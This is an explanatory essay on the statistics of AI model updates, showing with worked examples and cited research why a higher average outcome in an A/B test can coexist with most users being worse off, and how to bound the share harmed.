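# When a model update helps users on average but leaves most of them worse off

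## The average effect, the median effect and the share of users made worse off

A model update replaces a deployed AI model with a new version for the same users. Developers usually judge an update by whether it raises the mean of a user outcome, which is a result measured for one user over a stated period, such as income, a test score, wellbeing, or whether the user still has an account after three months. The standard method is an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old version (A) or the new version (B) and compares the two groups at the end. If the groups are large and group B has a clearly higher mean, the update very probably raised the outcome on average, but it may still have lowered the outcome for most users.

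Suppose an update causes nine out of ten users to lose 1 point each and the tenth to gain 20. The average effect is +1.1 points, yet 90% of the users are worse off, and the median effect, the middle value when the effects are sorted, is −1. Any gain above 9 points for the tenth user would keep the average positive. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, make the same observation about treatments of any kind. They also mention the reverse pattern, in which most people do well but a small group suffers severe harm, as in an adverse reaction to a vaccine.

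The average effect can also be positive when a slim majority of people fail to benefit. In *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022) present a hypothetical distribution of effects in which only 49.75% of people benefit but outliers pull the mean above zero.

### Two outcomes for each user

The word "effect" needs care here, because a user's outcome can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. A student's marks may go up over a school year with either version. Statisticians therefore give each user two potential outcomes. For user i, Yᵢ(0) is the outcome this user would have over the period with the old model, and Yᵢ(1) is the outcome the same user would have over the same period with the new one. The individual effect is the difference between them:

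τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Each user uses only one of the two versions. As Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?*, if someone cancels a subscription under version B, nobody can ever know whether that person would have stayed under version A. The individual effect is still well defined, but an A/B test does not measure it. For some quantities, the developer can calculate only bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the observed data.

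The average effect is the mean of the individual effects. The median effect is the value that half of users fall below, and other quantiles work the same way. To find the quantile β, Du and Li sort the n effects from lowest to highest and take the one in position nβ, rounded up. In the ten-user example, positions one to nine all hold −1, so every quantile up to the 90th percentile is −1, and only higher quantiles show the 20-point gain. The share made worse off is the proportion of users whose individual effect is negative, which Kallus calls the "fraction negatively affected".

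None of these numbers can replace the others. The share made worse off depends only on the direction of each effect, so a loss of 1 point and a loss of 100 count the same. The average also depends on size, so a single large gain can offset many small losses. This matters most for outcomes with a heavy tail, where rare extreme values contribute much of the total, as they often do with income. The worst-tenth average is the mean individual effect among the 10% of users affected worst (in finance, the conditional value at risk at the 10% level). In the ten-user example it is −1, which is mild. Suppose instead that nine users gain 1 point and one loses 5. The average effect is now +0.4 and only 10% are worse off, but the worst-tenth average is −5.

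Many users may also feel no effect. If the outcome is retention, scored 1 if the user stays and 0 if the user leaves, the individual effect can only be +1, 0 or −1. Kallus gives a simple case in which the four combinations (stays with both versions, leaves with both, stays only with the old, stays only with the new) are equally common. The average effect is zero, but a quarter of users lose, a quarter gain and half are unaffected. It is true that most users are no worse off but false that most users benefit, so a developer has to say which claim it is making. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla count a person as having benefited only if the gain exceeds a threshold that the analyst sets, and a threshold above zero excludes trivial gains.

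A subgroup average effect is the average effect among users who share recorded characteristics, such as country, age or type of subscription. Because it is still an average, it can be positive even when most users in the subgroup are worse off. If the ten users were all students on the free plan in one country, the subgroup average effect for such students would be +1.1, even though nine of the ten would be worse off.

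### Five users whose group improves while four of them lose

Comparing the medians of the two groups can also mislead an analyst, even though the median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. In the smaller example below, each of the five users represents a fifth of a large user base, so both arms of an A/B test contain many users of every kind.

| User | Outcome with the old model | Outcome with the new model | Individual effect |
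|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | +4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The mean outcome rises from 3 to 3.5. Sorted from lowest to highest, the outcomes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before the update and 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 after it. The median and every other quantile therefore also rise by 0.5, and a chart would show the whole distribution shifted to the right, with no outliers. Yet four of the five users lose half a point, so the median effect is −0.5 and the share made worse off is 80%.

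User 1 moved from the lowest outcome to the highest, and everyone else dropped one place. User 2 now has the lowest outcome, 1.5, which is better than user 1's old outcome but worse than the 2 that user 2 had before. Likewise, every other user who was made worse off now has an outcome slightly above that of the user who previously held their new place, and slightly below their own earlier outcome.

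The mean comes through this reshuffling unharmed because it is a sum divided by a count, and the order in which one adds and subtracts makes no difference to a sum:

mean of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = mean of Yᵢ(1) − mean of Yᵢ(0)

The average effect is the mean new outcome minus the mean old outcome, so it doesn't depend on which old outcome belongs to which new one. An A/B test can therefore estimate it by measuring each mean in a different group, even though no user supplies both outcomes. This property is rather unusual. Odds ratios, for instance, are not weighted averages of individual effects, as Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020) note in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*.

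A median works differently because it is the middle value, and the user who holds that value can change. In the table, the middle old outcome belongs to user 3 (3 points) and the middle new outcome belongs to user 4 (3.5 points). Subtracting the old median from the new one therefore compares user 4 under the new model with user 3 under the old, which gives +0.5. But both users lost, since user 3 went from 3 to 2.5 and user 4 from 4 to 3.5.

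A "quantile treatment effect" is the difference between the same quantile of two groups, though the name suggests an effect on individuals. The economists Imbens and Wooldridge warned that analysts define such effects as differences between the two groups' outcome distributions and "not as quantiles of the unit level effect". Kallus (2022) quotes and builds on this remark in *Treatment Effect Risk*, adding that comparing the lowest tenth of one group with the lowest tenth of the other does not describe any actual tenth of the population.

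Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, analysed a job-training experiment in which the programme raised mean earnings by about $1,790. The estimated gap between the groups was $1,040 at the median, $2,780 at the 90th percentile and zero at the 10th. The zero does not show that the training had no effect on the people who would have earned least without it. Some of them could have gained a lot, provided that other people's earnings fell to the low levels they left.

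The same confusion appears in advertising. Mullahy (2017), in *Individual Results May Vary*, discusses nivolumab, a lung-cancer drug whose maker promised patients "a chance to live longer". In the trial, median survival was 12.2 months with nivolumab and 9.4 months with docetaxel, the chemotherapy it was compared with. A patient cannot learn from this 2.8-month difference how likely she is to live longer on nivolumab than she would on docetaxel, because it is the difference between the middle patient in one group and the middle patient in the other.

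Imbens and Wooldridge held that a policymaker's choice should follow from preferences over the two distributions of outcomes, so they did not regard the gap between distributions as second best. Athey and Imbens likewise argue that someone who must give everybody the same treatment does not need to know how each person's outcome would change, though they make an exception for cases such as legal settings. Kallus objects that this treats the decision as a choice between two lotteries. In the five-user example, someone about to be assigned a random place in the table would choose the new model, but four of the five people who already know their place would choose the old one.

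### What rank preservation would add

We can infer individual effects from the group's outcomes if we assume rank preservation, or rank invariance, which means that each user keeps the same place in the order of outcomes whichever model they use. Among the five users, the person with an outcome of 1 under the old model would then get 1.5 under the new one, the person with 2 would get 2.5, and so on up to 5.5. Everyone would gain half a point. The old and new lists of outcomes are the same as in the table, but matching them this way changes the share of users made worse off from 80% to zero.

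Under this assumption, an analyst can calculate individual effects from the group data by lining up the two sorted lists and taking the gap at each place. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* states as a standard result that, with rank invariance, the gaps between quantiles have the same distribution as the individual effects.

The median effect is then the median of those gaps. It can differ from the change in the group's median even when everyone keeps their rank, although Athey and Imbens treat the two as equal in that case. If three users go from 10, 20 and 30 points to 12, 19 and 32, their order stays the same and the group's median falls by 1, but two of the three gain 2 points, so the median effect is +2. The two numbers agree if the gaps rise or fall steadily from the lowest-ranked user to the highest.

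Without rank preservation, comparing the sorted lists shows only the smallest amount by which an update could have changed users' outcomes. The same 2022 paper lists a second standard result, that the average squared gap between quantiles never exceeds the average squared individual effect. For the five users, the squared gaps average 0.25 and the squared individual effects average 4.25.

Whether the assumption is believable depends on the outcome. Melly and Wüthrich (2016), in *Local quantile treatment effects*, describe the idea behind it as an underlying "proneness", such as a tendency to learn fast or die early, that the treatment does not change. They find it natural where a treatment is unlikely to make weak subjects robust and robust ones weak. It is implausible for wages in different sectors, since the best professors of philosophy are unlikely to be the best bricklayers. The assumption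 could hold for some model updates and fail for others. Scores in a mathematics course probably depend far more on what students already know than on the version of their tutoring model, so an update may leave the students' ranking largely unchanged. An update that makes a model better at writing Python and worse at writing Welsh will reorder its users, because it helps and hurts different people. Athey and Imbens add that the assumption in general has no testable implications, so an analyst who relies on it has to argue for it from knowledge of the case.

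### Win probability and head-to-head win rates

People often mistake the win probability for the share of users who gain. The win probability is the chance that a randomly chosen user of the new model has a better outcome than a randomly chosen user of the old one, with a tie usually counting as half a win. It is also called the probability of superiority, the Mann–Whitney parameter or the D-value.

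Pairing each of the five users' new outcomes with each of the five old ones gives 25 equally likely pairs. A new outcome of 1.5 beats one old outcome, 2.5 beats two, 3.5 beats three, 4.5 beats four and 5.5 beats all five. That makes 15 wins in 25, a win probability of 60%. Only 20% of users do better with the new model, so reading the win probability as the share of users who benefit would be a serious error. If the users kept their ranks, the win probability would still be 60%, but all of them would do better.

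The share of users who gain is the probability that Yᵢ(1) > Yᵢ(0), which compares each person with themselves. The win probability is the probability that Yᵢ(1) > Yⱼ(0), where i and j are different people. Greenland and colleagues wrote their paper because a 2016 article in *The American Statistician* had overlooked this difference and described the D-value as the proportion of patients who get worse after treatment. The article's example was a weight-loss drug that left patients one pound lighter on average than a placebo, with a D-value of 0.486. Greenland and colleagues reply that if the drug takes exactly one pound off everybody, it has harmed no one, so 48.6% cannot be the share of patients who got worse.

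The two probabilities are equal if a person's outcome under one treatment is independent of their outcome under the other. Greenland and colleagues call that assumption untenable, because a person has the same age, sex, genome and starting weight under either treatment. A user likewise has the same skills and habits with either version of a model.

The win probability can even be below one half when most users gain, or above one half when most lose. This is known as Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand, who described it in 1992. Dean Eckles retells Hand's example in the blog post *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023). A treatment takes three equally common kinds of people from 5 to 0, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. Two thirds of them gain, but the win probability is only one third. This reverses the five-user pattern, with one large loss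 in place of one large gain. The paradox can also occur in ordinary-looking data. Greenland and colleagues report that if outcomes in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it can arise whenever the two means are less than 1.35 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to any win probability between 17% and 83%. A developer who measures a win probability of 80% therefore can't rule out from that figure alone that most users lost.

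A win probability close to 50% is equally weak evidence that an update did little for people. If a thousand users have outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and each gains half a point, everyone is better off but the win probability is only 50.05%. Eckles writes that it could come arbitrarily close to zero in such a case, but this is a mistake, because it cannot fall below one half when everyone gains. For any two users, the new outcome of the one who did better under the old model is higher than the other's old outcome, so at least one of the two possible comparisons between them favors the new version.

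Eckles also mentions that the win probability is not transitive, which is a problem for developers who release successive versions. Suppose users fall into equal thirds, with outcomes of 3, 5 and 7 under the first version, 1, 6 and 8 under the second, and 2, 4 and 9 under the third. The second version beats the first in five of the nine possible pairings of outcomes, the third beats the second in five of nine, and the first beats the third in five of nine. A developer who followed the win probability could therefore move from the first version to the second, then to the third, and then back to the first, while the mean outcome stayed at 5. The win probability is the right measure mainly in contests, where all that counts is finishing ahead of somebody else, as when a freelancer bids against rivals who still use the old model. It is the wrong measure of whether users are better off than they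 would have been without the update.

AI developers more often publish another kind of head-to-head win rate, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and picks the better one. Because both models answer the same prompt, Hand's paradox does not arise for the prompts themselves. But the win rate is a share of prompts, not users, so people who send more prompts count for more. If one user sends eight prompts and four others send three each, the new model could win all eight of the first user's prompts and one of the three from each of the others. Its win rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60%, but four of the five users would get worse answers to most of their prompts. The judge's verdict is also a proxy outcome, measured in place of the result that matters. For example, a student may prefer the answer that does the exercise for her and then score lower in the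 exam.

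## When a positive average means that most users gain, and when it does not

To conclude from a positive average that most users gain, a developer must also know something about how the effect varies between users. In the simplest case, the update changes every user's outcome by the same amount, so each user's effect equals the average and everyone gains.

Symmetry is a weaker condition. It means that for every user whose effect is some distance below the mean, another user's effect is equally far above it. If the mean effect μ is positive, a user with an effect of zero or less is at least μ below the mean, so the matching user is at least μ above it and gains at least 2μ. Users who don't gain therefore can't outnumber those who do, but the two groups can be equal in size. If half of users gain 50 points and half lose 40, the effects are symmetric about a mean of +5, and exactly half of users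 gain.

When the effects on users follow a bell curve with a positive mean, a majority always gains, but that majority can be small. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 20, 52% of users gain and 48% lose. Bell-shaped outcomes in both groups of an A/B test don't establish that most users gain, because the effects may still have another shape.

### A mean effect larger than the spread of effects

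Without symmetry, a guarantee can come from the size of the mean relative to σ, the standard deviation of the individual effects, which measures how widely they spread around μ. Cantelli's inequality, named after the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, holds whenever μ is positive:

share of users who do not gain ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

If μ is larger than σ, the right-hand side is below one half, so most users gain. If μ is twice σ, at least 80% do.

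Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a two-line proof, which works for individual effects as follows. Assign each user i the number

(μ − τᵢ + σ²/μ)² / (μ + σ²/μ)²

This number is a ratio of squares, so it is never negative. If a user does not gain, τᵢ is zero or less, so the number is at least 1. Its average over all users is therefore at least the share who do not gain. Because μ − τᵢ averages zero and its square averages σ², the top of the fraction averages σ² + σ⁴/μ². Dividing by the bottom gives an overall average of σ²/(σ² + μ²).

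Cantelli's limit is the tightest possible using only μ and σ. The share of users who do not gain reaches it when the update has no effect on them and everyone else gains the same amount. If each unaffected user instead lost a tiny amount, μ and σ would hardly change, so the share made worse off can also come very close to the limit.

Knowing the shape of the distribution helps. Ion and colleagues also derive limits for distributions that are symmetric, have a single peak, or both. Applied to individual effects, their formulas give these maximum shares of users who do not gain:

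| Mean effect divided by σ | Any distribution | Symmetric | Single peak | Symmetric with a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 50% | 99.7% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 73.3% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 5.6% |

If the distribution of gains and losses across users has a single peak, a mean gain above about 0.775 standard deviations is enough to ensure that most users gain. But an update that helps one kind of user and hurts another may well produce two peaks, so a developer needs a reason to assume there is only one.

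In the ten-user example, where nine users lose 1 point and one gains 20, the mean effect is 1.1 and σ is 6.3. Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 97% of users fail to gain, and the actual share is 90%.

### A limit on how much anyone can gain

If no user can gain more than G, at least μ/G of users must gain. This is because a share p of users who each gain at most G can add at most pG to the average, and the other users add nothing or lower it. In the ten-user example, G is 20 and μ is 1.1, so at least 5.5% of users must gain, and 10% do.

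A rise in the average usually guarantees only that a small share of people gained. On a test scored from 0 to 100, nobody can gain more than 100 points, so a 1-point rise in the average proves only that at least 1% of students gained. To prove that a majority gained, the average would have to rise by more than 50 points, which is half of the largest possible gain.

If we know that the losses are large, the minimum share of gainers is higher, because the gainers must make up for those losses too. For example, if everyone who fails to gain loses at least 1 point, as in the ten-user example, the condition becomes 20p − (1 − p) ≥ 1.1, and the minimum share rises from 5.5% to 10%. Knowing that nobody loses much doesn't raise the minimum, because a few gainers can easily offset small losses.

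### Why an A/B test seldom shows how widely effects vary

Cantelli's inequality rarely helps in practice because an A/B test does not measure σ. It measures the standard deviation of the outcomes in each group, σ₀ with the old model and σ₁ with the new one. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, explain that these two numbers only place σ between their difference and their sum:

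|σ₁ − σ₀| ≤ σ ≤ σ₁ + σ₀

This follows from the formula for the variance of a difference, σ² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁, where ρ is the correlation between users' outcomes with the old model and their outcomes with the new one. The test can't measure ρ, since no user supplies both outcomes. At ρ = 1, the users who do best with one version also do best with the other, and σ equals |σ₀ − σ₁|. At ρ = −1, the users who do best with one version do worst with the other, and σ equals σ₀ + σ₁.

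Suppose an update raises the mean score by 1 point and the standard deviation is 20 in both groups. Then σ could be anything from 0 (everybody gains exactly 1 point) to 40. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that most users gain only if σ is below 1, which requires a correlation of about 0.999. Even at a correlation of 0.9, σ is about 9, and the inequality allows for almost 99% of users not gaining. Galanter and colleagues also give a range for scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, which can be tighter but often isn't. If the scores run from 0 to 100 and the means are 50 and 51, σ can still be anything from 0 to 40. We could prove from the group data alone that μ exceeds σ only if the average rise were larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, here 40 points.

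Outcomes can have the same standard deviation under two models even when the update affects users differently. In the earlier five-user example, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41 under both models, but the individual effects have a standard deviation of 2, and four of the five users lose. Several groups studying depression argued that if outcomes vary equally in both arms of a trial, there is little evidence that choosing treatments patient by patient would bring meaningful benefits. Galanter and colleagues call this incorrect, because the same ratio of variances is compatible with many levels of benefit.

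Unequal standard deviations are more informative. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 with the old model and 25 with the new one, σ must be at least 5. If outcomes vary less with the new model, the update must on the whole have done more for users who would have had poor outcomes with the old one. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits this point to Raudenbush and Bloom. But the developer can't tell from either pattern how many users gained.

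### Yes/no outcomes

For yes-or-no outcomes such as retention or passing an exam, the update's effect on each user is +1, 0 or −1, so the average effect is the share of users helped minus the share harmed. A positive average therefore means that the update helps more users than it harms. It may still help only a minority, because most users may be unaffected.

Suppose retention rises from 60% to 63%. The update harms users who would stay with the old model but leave with the new one. Their share cannot exceed the 60% who stay with the old model or the 37% who leave with the new one, so it is at most 37%. Kallus proves that, without further information about users, every value from 0% to 37% is consistent with the test results. The table shows both extremes and the case in which a user's two outcomes are independent.

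| What the user would do | Nobody harmed | Independent outcomes | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with either model | 60% | 37.8% | 23% |
| Leave with either model | 37% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Stay only with the new model (helped) | 3% | 25.2% | 40% |
| Stay only with the old model (harmed) | 0% | 22.2% | 37% |

In every column, the share of users helped is 3 percentage points larger than the share harmed, but it is never a majority, because only the 40% who would have left with the old model can benefit by staying. For any yes/no outcome, if the old success rate is above 50%, a developer can reject the claim that most users benefit before running any test.

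A rise from 60% to 63% means that 3% of users were helped and nobody was harmed only if the correlation between a user's two outcomes is about 0.94. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that mild assumptions about the correlation narrow the range of possible values for the share of users harmed, and that the lowest value can then be above zero even when the average effect is positive. In the retention example, if the correlation is between 0 and 0.5, the update harms between 10% and 22% of users.

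A developer can turn any score into a yes/no outcome by choosing a pass mark. A higher pass rate then means that more users crossed the mark upward than downward, but scores can change without crossing it. With a pass mark of 2.5 in the five-user example, the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% because User 1 now passes and nobody newly fails, even though four of the five users score lower than before.

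### Unequal use

Most of the guarantees above fail when the effects are heavily skewed. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (Su and Li, 2022) notes that the usual methods of estimating an average can also perform poorly when the effects have heavy tails. We have several reasons to expect skewed effects from AI models. The easiest to measure is that some people use them far more than others.

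Imagine that 10 users send 100 requests each and gain 5 points per request from an update, while 90 users send 2 requests each and lose 10 points per request. The heavy users account for 1,000 of the 1,180 requests. If nᵢ is the number of requests from user i, dᵢ is that user's average change per request and N is the number of users, there are two natural averages:

per-request average = Σ nᵢdᵢ / Σ nᵢ = (5,000 − 1,800) / 1,180 = +2.7

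per-user average = Σ dᵢ / N = (50 − 900) / 100 = −8.5

The average change per request exceeds the average change per user by the covariance of nᵢ and dᵢ divided by the mean number of requests per user, where nᵢ is the number of requests user i makes and dᵢ is the average change for that user. The two averages are equal if heavy and light users fare equally well on average, and the difference grows as the gains concentrate among heavy users.

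The disagreement also occurs in real tests. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) cites a report from the search company Yandex that the two versions of a metric can point in different directions, and notes that many papers from LinkedIn, Microsoft, Uber and Yandex use the per-event version. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) warns that a few "power users" often generate most of the events on online platforms, and that raw event counts have led to conclusions with the wrong sign. In *A Dirty Dozen* (2017), an account of mistakes in Microsoft's A/B tests, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues prefer the per-user average, partly because it weights everyone equally and is less sensitive to outliers.

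Per-user averages can also mislead. In one of the Microsoft tests, moving a block of links higher on the MSN home page cut its click rate per user by 40%. Clicks rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%. Similarly, if an AI update encouraged people to attempt harder tasks, their average rating per answer might fall even though they were getting more done. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of such a ratio separately.

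The result also depends on what counts as the user's outcome. If the outcome is total points over the period, each of the 10 heavy users gains 500 and each of the 90 light users loses 20. The average effect is +32 points per user, although 90% of users are worse off. Weighting users equally does not prevent this, because a few large gains can still outweigh many small losses in the mean.

Actual use is at least as uneven as in this example. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one model on Alibaba Cloud, about 1%, sent 90% of the requests to it. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another platform. Users sent more than 19,000 requests each on average, but most sent relatively few. However, a client or user in these datasets may not be one person. An Alibaba client can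 be an application with many users, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of their heaviest users are automated systems. A per-client average could therefore give a chatbot with a million users the same weight as one hobbyist.

Test prompts can have the same imbalance. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that researchers use to build benchmarks. They found that WildChat over-represents highly proficient power users, so an improvement on prompts drawn from it may not help a typical user.

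### Gains and losses that compound

Skew can also develop among people who start out identical. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) discusses a gamble in which a fair coin raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Suppose a new model's business advice has these results each month, while the old model's advice would have left everyone's wealth unchanged. After one month, half the users are ahead and mean wealth has risen by 5%.

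The mean grows by a factor of 1.05 each month, so after 20 months it is 1.05²⁰, or 2.65, times the starting wealth. But for an individual, one good month and one bad month together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median user has ten of each and ends with 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, times the starting wealth. A user needs at least 12 good months to end with a gain, and only about 25% of users have that many.

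*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few people with exponentially growing wealth dominate the mean, while almost everyone else ends up with almost nothing. After 20 months, the luckiest 2% of users hold nearly half of all the wealth. After 100 months, mean wealth is more than 130 times the starting amount, but only about 14% of users have more than they started with. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports that economists dispute the wider theory that the physicist Ole Peters has built on such gambles. The figures above don't depend on that theory, because they follow from arithmetic alone.

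A short test would miss the problem, because most users end up worse off only with repetition. This happens because the results multiply. If independent gains and losses were added instead, with a positive mean each time, most people would eventually come out ahead. The developer also could not find the losers by comparing subgroups, because only luck separates them from the winners.

### Tools that reward existing skill

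An update can also help only those users who already have some skill, a pattern that economists call complementarity. Suppose a new model gives longer and more technical answers. Reading them takes every user an extra hour a week, but one user in five knows enough to act on them and saves eight hours. The average user then saves 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 hours a week, even though 80% of users lose an hour. If a fifth of users gain and the rest lose, the overall average is positive whenever the winners' average gain is more than four times the losers' average loss. Similarly, in a Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost.

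Usage data suggest that the conditions for complementarity are common. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users over six months of 2024. The more active users brought more complex and more professional tasks and completed more of them. This evidence is only indirect, because the study did not compare two models and relied on a language model to judge whether each task was complete. Human annotators often disagreed with those judgements and with each other, so Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's request was.

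Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that practice closes the gap between skilled and unskilled users. Users who later became very active already behaved differently in their early conversations, and individual users' completion rates rose by no more than 2% over the period. If skilled people are also the heaviest users, a per-request average gives the most weight to the users most likely to gain. A developer who recorded skill before the test could at least compare the average effects for skilled and unskilled users.

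## What a randomised test can show about the share made worse off

An A/B test cannot measure the share of users made worse off, however many people take part. With unlimited users, the developer would know exactly what share of users would reach each outcome with either model. But the share made worse off also depends on which old and new outcomes belong to the same person, and each person's outcome is observed with only one model. Comparing subgroups can still show which kinds of users lose on average.

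In the earlier five-user example, the old outcomes were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the new ones were 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The table shows four ways to match the old outcomes with the new ones.

| New outcomes of users 1 to 5, in order | Average effect | Median effect | Share made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0% |
| 3.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 40% |
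| 4.5, 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 60% |
| 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 80% |

An A/B test would produce the same data in all four cases. Each user stands for a fifth of a large user base, so mixtures of these patterns can leave any share of users from 0 to 80% worse off. The share can't go higher because the fifth of users who reach 5.5 with the new model must have gained. The matching that leaves the most users worse off is not the one with the lowest median effect, so an analyst has to work out the limits for each quantity separately.

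Statisticians say that the data do not identify the share made worse off. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus proves that exceptions are very rare for yes/no outcomes, because the data identify the share only if, in every group of users with the same recorded characteristics, everyone has the same outcome with at least one of the two models. For example, if everyone in a group would leave with the old model, the new model can't make any of them worse off. In most real data, some users in each group stay and others leave, so the developer can only calculate bounds on the share.

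### Bounds for yes/no outcomes

Let p₀ be the share of users who would stay with the old model and p₁ the share who would stay with the new one. As in the earlier retention example, the share who lose can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. It also equals the share who gain plus p₀ − p₁, so if retention falls, at least p₀ − p₁ of users must lose. Together these give

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

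In that example, where retention rises from 60% to 63%, the range is 0 to 37%.

The developer can narrow this range by applying the formula within each subgroup and averaging the results. Suppose there are two equal groups of users, and retention rises from 90% to 96% in the first but stays at 30% in the second. Overall retention rises from 60% to 63%. At most 4% of the first group can be worse off, because only 4% leave with the new model, and at most 30% of the second group can be, because only 30% would have stayed with the old one. Averaging these two limits lowers the upper limit for all users from 37% to 17%.

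Other ways of dividing the users may raise the lower limit instead. If retention rises from 50% to 62% among students and falls from 70% to 64% among an equal number of professionals, overall retention again rises from 60% to 63%. At least 6% of the professionals must lose, which is 3% of all users. The upper limits are 38% for students and 36% for professionals, so the overall upper limit remains 37%. To lower it, the developer needs characteristics that separate users who would probably stay with either model from users who would probably leave with either.

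Good predictors of the outcome are therefore useful even if they don't predict who responds to the update. In a simulation by Kallus, the share made worse off could be anything from 0 to 50% when users' characteristics did not predict their outcomes at all. As he made the characteristics more predictive, the range shrank towards a single value of 25%. A developer with a long record of each user's behaviour could narrow the range much more than one who knows only each user's country.

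The lower limit is the net loss of retained users in the subgroups where retention fell, as a share of all users. The data can't show which individuals lost, but Kallus suggests starting an investigation with those subgroups. The developer has to estimate how the effect varies with many characteristics at once, often with machine learning, and the estimates may be wrong. Kallus designed his method so that such errors widen the bounds without making them false, provided that the developer knows the probability of assigning each user to each version, which the developer sets in an A/B test.

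If each subgroup gets whichever version has the higher retention there, some users may still get the version that is worse for them. Kallus shows that the data can never prove that this has happened, but can seldom rule it out. In the example with loyal users, it could happen to up to 17% of users.

### Bounds for scores and other numerical outcomes

For an outcome such as a test score, the same reasoning works with a threshold. Suppose 70% of users would score 50 or less with the old model, and 45% would score below 50 with the new one. Even if all of that 45% were among the 70%, that would leave 25% of users who score 50 or less with the old model and 50 or more with the new one. Those users can't be worse off with the new model, so at most 75% of all users can be.

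An analyst can repeat this for every threshold y and keep the tightest result. If F₀(y) is the share of users with an old outcome of y or less, and F₁(y) is the share with a new outcome below y, then

largest value of [F₁(y) − F₀(y)] ≤ share made worse off ≤ 1 − largest value of [F₀(y) − F₁(y)]

where the lower limit is zero if F₁(y) never exceeds F₀(y). For the five users, the largest value of F₀(y) − F₁(y) is 20%, which gives the upper limit of 80%. Kallus's general version chooses the thresholds separately in each subgroup and averages the results.

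This range is very wide when the average rises only slightly. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups and the mean rises by 1 point, the share of users below any given outcome differs between the groups by at most 2 percentage points. Up to 98% of users could then be worse off, and the median effect could be anywhere from −26 to +28 points.

Economists studied this problem long before online A/B tests became common. Du and Li credit Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) with first formally proposing to study the distribution of individual effects. Heckman and his co-authors, who were evaluating social programmes, considered the distribution especially important when the people who gain cannot transfer their benefits to others. This is usually true of model updates too, since a user who saves time can't give it to a user who loses some. Fan and Park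 (2010) later derived the bounds on the quantiles of individual effects.

Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Inequality in treatment benefits*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017) ask whether a trial can show if a new treatment benefits many patients or only a few. They study ordinal outcomes, meaning ordered categories such as degrees of disability, and apply their method to a randomised trial to see whether the bounds can be informative. Their method also lets researchers tighten the bounds by ruling out some combinations of outcomes. For example, researchers could assume that the treatment harms nobody, a restriction mentioned in the working-paper version (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2015).

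With restrictions of this kind, putting the trial's observed proportions straight into the formula may not give estimates that approach the right bounds, however large the trial is. Huang and colleagues developed an estimator that does. But a developer who wants to know how many users lost can't use the no-harm restriction, because it assumes that nobody lost. For the five users, it would turn a range of 0 to 80% into exactly zero. Huang, Fang and colleagues, in *Constructing a confidence interval for the fraction who benefit from treatment*, propose a method that accounts for sampling error and needs no assumption about how patients' two outcomes are related.

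### The average effect on the worst-affected tenth

The worst-tenth average shows how much the worst-affected users lose. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus gives a general formula for the average effect on the worst-affected share α of users:

CVaR(α) = maximum over b of { b + (1/α) × mean of min(τᵢ − b, 0) }

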